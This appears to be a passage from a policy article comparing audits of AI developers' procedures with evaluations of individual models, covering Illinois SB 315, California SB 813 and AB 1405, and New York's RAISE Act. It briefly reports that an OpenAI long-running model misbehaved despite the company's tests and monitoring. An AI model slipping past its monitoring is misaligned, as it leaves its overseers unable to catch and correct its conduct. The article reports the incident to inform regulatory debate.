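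The usual alternative is a threshold for the computation used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set one at 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it has more time to compute them. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, yet would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Training computation is also hard to define. If a training run fails and engineers restart it from a checkpoint, it is unclear whether the wasted computation should count.

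CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* defends compute thresholds as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and notes that computation correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model. The restriction to a given type matters because o1 was a new type of model.

A law could instead apply once a model shows a dangerous ability, but Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have an incentive not to look for one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for revising its policy.

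Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law requiring a disclosure for every new model has to define which updates count as "new". A strict definition would cover every minor adjustment, while a loose one could miss important changes. They would instead have a developer report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems. Between reports, the developer would disclose any major decision likely to increase ability substantially or add serious risk. The same duties would apply whether Heron's laboratory called the June system a new model, an update or a new product.

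Somebody still has to judge what counts as "substantial". Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that, but think it is better to argue about abilities and risks than about where one model ends and another begins.

Some dangers also come from a combination of models. In one example, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks secret biology knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass an evaluation on its own, but the two together could be dangerous. Other dangers, such as a disloyal employee or a stolen training method, would not appear in any model's test results.

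Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank continuously. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve the drug itself. A hosted model resembles the financial product because its operator can change a filter or prompt at any time. A model with published weights is more like the drug because better management at the developer cannot change the copies people already have. The comparison supports regulating the developer of a hosted model, but also making a separate decision before anyone publishes weights.

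### The case for judging each model

Good procedures make mistakes less common, but a user encounters one particular system. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, a developer's good average record offers little reassurance. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved despite the company's tests and monitoring, and an audit of those procedures beforehand might reasonably have been favourable.

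Audits can also reward paperwork. An auditor can easily confirm that a company held a meeting, signed a form and filed a report, but may struggle to judge whether the test discussed there was any good. A company that writes its own rules can also make compliance easier by promising less. Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that evaluators who see only the evidence a developer selects are "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

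The third difficulty is that a regulator refusing permission must specify what it is refusing. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it named those models. A regulator with power only over the developer would have to fine the company, close it or do nothing. Closing a company with millions of users is so drastic that the regulator might hesitate even when one model was clearly dangerous. An order to withdraw the June version of Heron and restore the May version would be easier to justify, but someone would have to identify both versions.

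These objections are strongest against a law under which regulators examine only the organisation, which Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose. They allow for requirements about particular models, and take no position on whether the rules should be as light as disclosure or as strict as the licensing of nuclear plants. They mainly discuss which companies a law should cover and how broadly regulators should examine them. A regulator could adopt their approach and still decide separately on each dangerous release.

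### What Illinois audits

The Illinois law usually known as SB 315 passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law combines both kinds of threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

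From 2028, such a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act's main section, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but for security reasons it may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

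The Act requires an audit of the company's procedures but does not require auditors to test its models, although Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* gives the impression that they will. The audit will include records about models, because the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified model. An auditor could discover that Heron's laboratory had skipped the assessment for June, but would not have to ask Heron any questions about pathogens. The audit provisions do not stop a release after an unfavourable report, though the Act establishes civil penalties for violations.

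The Act sets one condition for operating at all. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's addresses and owners. This clearance rule does not depend on how any model performed in an evaluation.

### What California and New York examine

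California's SB 813, signed on 9 September 2026, creates a system for recognising auditors. The Act's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These organizations must be able to assess the risks of an AI system or model, and the audits defined in the law assess "internal controls, processes, or systems". The law therefore allows for work on both models and procedures but requires neither. If someone later sues over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

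A companion law, AB 1405, creates the state's register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Registration begins to matter by 2029, but it applies to auditors and involves no examination of any developer or model. The software industry group BSA argued that a framework like SB 813's was premature because California had no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. That is a fair point about the order, but a state that wanted to require audits later would first need competent auditors.

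New York's RAISE Act requires safety plans, which cover the developer's procedures, and transparency reports, which cover its models. In both, the developer describes its own work. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped the third-party audits in earlier drafts. A bill to add outside verification, covered in Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026), followed in May 2026 and went to committee.

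A large developer will need a current disclosure on file to operate a frontier model in New York, as in Illinois. PolicyRisk's *S 8828* puts the fine for a missing or false disclosure at $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.04% of the $1 billion in annual research spending that would bring a company under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal.

| Law | Models | Procedures | Independent examination |
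|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer publishes its own assessments | Auditor checks compliance and internal controls | Required every year from 2028, for procedures |
| California SB 813 | Recognised verifiers may assess risks | Audits may assess controls and processes | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | None | None | Registers the auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer publishes its own reports | Developer publishes its own safety plan | Not required |

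Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that California's earlier law, SB 53, like New York's, calls for developers to describe how they use third parties, which leaves outside assessment to each company's own policy.

Connecticut comes closer to examining the systems themselves. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state passed a law in May 2026 that set up a pilot in which up to five approved organisations can assess AI systems against state standards. Companies take part voluntarily.

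### Did conditional commitments produce any legislation?

None of these state laws requires a developer to stop if a model reaches a certain score. In the online discussion of Anthropic's revised policy in 2026, one critic argued that this was the predictable result of a bad choice. In the critic's view, people worried about AI had to choose around 2023 between asking governments to act directly, for example through liability or limits on computing, and promoting if-then commitments. The critic guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and money had gone into plans based on such commitments. But the critic said nobody had worked out how to connect an evaluation to a law, and the companies that made commitments had come to regret them.

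A defender of the commitments replied that attempts to slow AI directly had achieved even less. The defender said that testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave, and that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both contain significant parts of the idea. Another participant objected that much safety research had nothing to do with the commitments, and that the main evaluation groups had changed their strategy at least a year earlier. The critic later lowered one of the estimates, saying that Anthropic's policy had driven perhaps 15–20% of its safety work.

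The laws partly support both sides. Illinois requires large developers to define capability thresholds, apply safeguards based on their assessments, and review both before deployment. This has the form of an if-then commitment, but the developer chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. The critic is therefore right that these state laws do not turn a particular test result into a legal prohibition, though the defender is right that the practice shaped what the laws require of companies.

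It is much harder to say whether direct regulation would have done better with the same effort. The critic cited SB 1047, which would have let California's attorney general seek damages if a developer's lack of reasonable care led to catastrophic harm. But the governor vetoed the bill, so it is weak evidence that direct regulation was politically easier. The critic also thought that thresholds based on computing power were the only ones with much chance of becoming law, and Illinois did use one to decide which developers to cover.

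### Using an audited procedure to choose what to test

The two approaches can work together if the developer's change procedure determines which versions need a new evaluation and an outsider audits that procedure. Illinois already has a limited form of this. A large developer's framework must describe the criteria the developer uses to decide whether a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new report, and the annual audit covers compliance with the framework. However, the Act sets no minimum standard for those criteria, and although the developer must publish the new report, the model does not have to achieve any particular result.

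A stronger version for Heron could work as follows:

1. The laboratory writes criteria that sort changes into minor and major ones, and a regulator approves them.
2. It records every change, along with the manifest of the resulting system and the reason for its label.
3. A minor change goes ahead after quick tests, while a version with a major change stays unreleased until it passes a full evaluation.
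4. Each year an auditor checks a random sample of the changes labelled minor, and repeats some of the tests.
5. If the auditor finds serious mislabelling, the laboratory loses the right to sort its own changes until it has fixed the procedure.

The third step gives the regulator a specific version that it can refuse. The fifth provides a penalty harsher than a critical report but much milder than closing the company.

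Suppose the laboratory makes 200 changes in a year and labels 190 of them minor. If ten of those labels are wrong, an auditor who checks 30 at random has about an 83% chance of finding at least one error. If only one is wrong, the chance is about 16% (30/190). Such an audit would probably catch a careless or dishonest developer but miss a rare mistake by a careful one. The auditor could improve the odds by concentrating on changes to the weights and the most important filters, but would still arrive months after some changes reached the public, so the quick tests before each minor change remain necessary.

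### What the two sides would still dispute

Supporters of both approaches could accept this procedure and still disagree about who should write the criteria. A developer knows its system best but has an incentive to call changes minor. A regulator has less incentive to do that but may lack the expertise to anticipate the next technique, just as the legislators who drafted SB 1047 failed to anticipate o1.

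They would also differ on smaller developers. A spending threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance and lets a regulator concentrate its limited staff on a few companies. But a model's danger does not depend on its maker's budget. If a firm that spends $50 million could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, the $1 billion rule would not cover it, while a rule about abilities would if someone tested the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan find this objection more worrying than evasion through shell companies, which courts already know how to handle, and admit that they have no very good answer to it.

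In Illinois the developer also selects and pays its auditor, so the auditor has an interest in being hired again, even though other financial ties are banned. Kalkar and colleagues also cite research that found evaluators and company staff often share social circles and ways of thinking about risk. Lawfare discusses a self-regulatory organisation, supervised by government, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Critics fear that such an organisation would be captured by the industry or would stifle development.

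The hardest disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the auditor approves of every procedure at Heron's laboratory, but the full evaluation of a new version is inconclusive. Someone who trusts good organisations would let the laboratory release it under close monitoring, while someone who wants proof about each model would keep it off the market. An audit of the laboratory cannot settle this, because they disagree about who should bear the risk of a mistake.
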